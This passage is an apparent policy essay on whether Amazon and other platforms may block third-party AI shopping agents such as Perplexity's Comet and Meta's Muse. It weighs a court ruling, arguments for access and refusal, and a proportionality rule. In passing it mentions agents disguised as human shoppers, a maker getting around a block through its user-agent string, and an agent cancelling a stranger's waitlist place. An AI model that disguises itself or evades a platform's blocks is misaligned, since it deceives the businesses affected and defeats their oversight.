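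Amazon has more power over the businesses that sell through its site. Since 4 March 2026, their contract with Amazon has included an Agent Policy, which sets requirements for AI agents and lets Amazon restrict the agents' access in some cases.

The ruling doesn't forbid technical blocking either. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon is also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI. It is less clear what happens when an agent's maker deliberately gets around a block, because the judges didn't need to resolve the dispute over Comet's user-agent string.

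The case itself continues in Chesney's court. Other federal appeals courts may disagree with the Ninth Circuit, and its reading of US law doesn't bind courts in other countries. In the European Union, a 2015 case between Ryanair and a Dutch price-comparison site also depended on contract terms. The EU's Court of Justice held that a company may use such terms to restrict how others use a database that neither copyright nor the EU's special database right protects. That site was a business serving the public, so the result might differ for an agent that works for one customer.

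### The argument for access

A customer is allowed to ask a friend to compare laptops on Amazon for them, and people who favour access see an agent as the same kind of help. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card details at the checkout. Amazon replied that Safari doesn't choose what to do next, whereas Perplexity itself had said that the Assistant "behaves like an efficient human shopper". This difference is real, but it doesn't show why customers can't delegate choices they are allowed to make themselves.

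Another argument for access is that a platform might cite safety to refuse agents when it really wants to protect its income. Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising in 2025, about a tenth of its revenue, according to TechSpot. An agent looking for the lightest laptop has little reason to spend time on sponsored products. Digiday described this threat to Amazon's advertising in August 2025, before the lawsuit.

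Amazon also has a competing product. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026) reports that Alexa for Shopping replaced Rufus in May and became part of the default search. If customers can't use outside agents on Amazon, more of them will probably use Amazon's own, and Amazon has no obvious reason to let it send them to a cheaper shop.

These motives don't make Amazon's safety concerns false. A better test is whether Amazon would admit an agent that met all its safety conditions. Its spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, said that agents should operate openly and respect a company's decision about whether to participate, and under that second condition Amazon could refuse an agent however safe it was.

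The dispute over Muse, Meta's agent, may show whether safety is Amazon's real reason for blocking it. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself, and about three weeks after the block Meta began signing some of Muse's requests. If Meta signed them all and resolved Amazon's concern about passwords, but Amazon still refused to admit Muse, safety would look much more like a pretext.

### The argument for refusal

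Hendrickson compared shopping agents to food-delivery apps, which need restaurants to cooperate. The comparison is weak when an agent runs one errand for one customer, since a restaurant doesn't usually ask who will eat the food. It works better for Perplexity or Meta as a company, because each builds a business on millions of such errands and leaves the shop to deal with what goes wrong.

A shop pays to answer an agent's searches even if the customer buys elsewhere. It may also have to handle a return if the agent orders the wrong item, or refund the payment if a thief uses the agent. Agents can harm other people too, as when one cancelled a stranger's place on a gym's waitlist. Trade groups for airlines, retailers and news publishers filed briefs in the Perplexity case, which suggests that many kinds of business could be affected.

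Amazon also says that Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials, while Meta says that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords". Both statements can be true, because Meta could store a password without passing it to the AI model. Amazon would still have to trust Meta to protect its customers' accounts, and it couldn't inspect or fix Meta's storage.

Most of these problems justify setting conditions on agents more easily than banning them completely. A rate limit deals with load, and asking customers to confirm orders can prevent mistaken ones. According to Digiday, Shopify's policy requires agents that buy for people to include a human review step. Amazon could adopt a similar rule, though it wouldn't address password storage.

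A small shop has a better case for banning agents than a large platform does, since it may not be able to afford software that separates good agents from bad ones. A ban by a small shop also does less harm, because customers can easily shop elsewhere. When Amazon refuses an agent, the agent loses access to one of the largest collections of products and prices. A duty to admit agents would therefore be easier to justify for Amazon than for an independent bookshop.

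### Restrictions in proportion to harm

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) takes the middle position that a platform may restrict agents in proportion to the harm it can demonstrate, and that agents must be transparent about what they are. Three cases show where this rule works and where it needs more detail.

Suppose an agent openly reads 20 product pages at each of three shops and then buys the cheapest laptop. At a fiftieth of a cent per page, the invented price used earlier for a search, the visit costs each shop less than half a cent. The two losing shops could also show that they lost a sale, but they would have lost it too if the customer had compared prices without an agent. If lost sales counted as harm, a shop could exclude any agent that helped its customers find a better price. The rule therefore can't count losses from ordinary competition as harm,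 and under that rule the shops should admit this agent.

Lost advertising is harder to classify. A news site may give away an article in return for attention to the advertisements beside it, and an agent that summarises the article gives the user its content without the advertisements. A fee or a subscription would be a proportionate response. A shop such as Amazon has a weaker claim, because it still earns money from what it sells to agents' users even if they skip its advertisements.

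The second agent openly makes 800,000 fare searches for one traveller. At the same price per search, this costs the airline $160, which could be more than it earns from the ticket. The effect on other customers depends on how fast the searches arrive. Spread over a day, they add about nine requests a second, which the small service in the earlier examples could absorb, but within an hour they add 222 a second and would overwhelm it. The airline shouldn't have to wait for its servers to fail before it slows the agent down, charges for the searches or offers stored prices. If it limited the agent to one search a second, the job would take more than nine days, which would give the agent's maker a good reason to search more selectively.

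Suppose that 10,000 agents make 80 searches each. The total is the same, but no single agent has done anything unreasonable. A rule that looks for harm agent by agent would leave the airline without a remedy, so the rule must also allow limits on agents as a group. Someone must also check the platform's figures, because a count of fares can be mistaken for a count of searches, as happened in the Etihad case. The airline has the logs that could show whether the figures are right, but the traveller doesn't.

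The third agent reorders printer paper through an ordinary browser while passing for a person. It does no visible harm, but it breaks the transparency requirement. Before refusing it, the shop could reasonably ask it to identify itself or ask the customer to confirm the order. Blocking immediately would also shut out people the detector had mistaken for agents.

Disguising an agent matters even when its task is harmless, because a shop that can't tell which visitors are agents can't measure the harm they do or limit them fairly. But developers have little reason to make their agents identify themselves if the shop then blocks them all, as Perplexity could expect from Amazon. Requiring agents to identify themselves is fair only if the platform promises not to refuse them just for being agents. A developer that still disguised its agent after such a promise would have a much weaker excuse than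 Perplexity had for Comet. Neither US hacking law nor the August ruling requires Amazon to make that promise.
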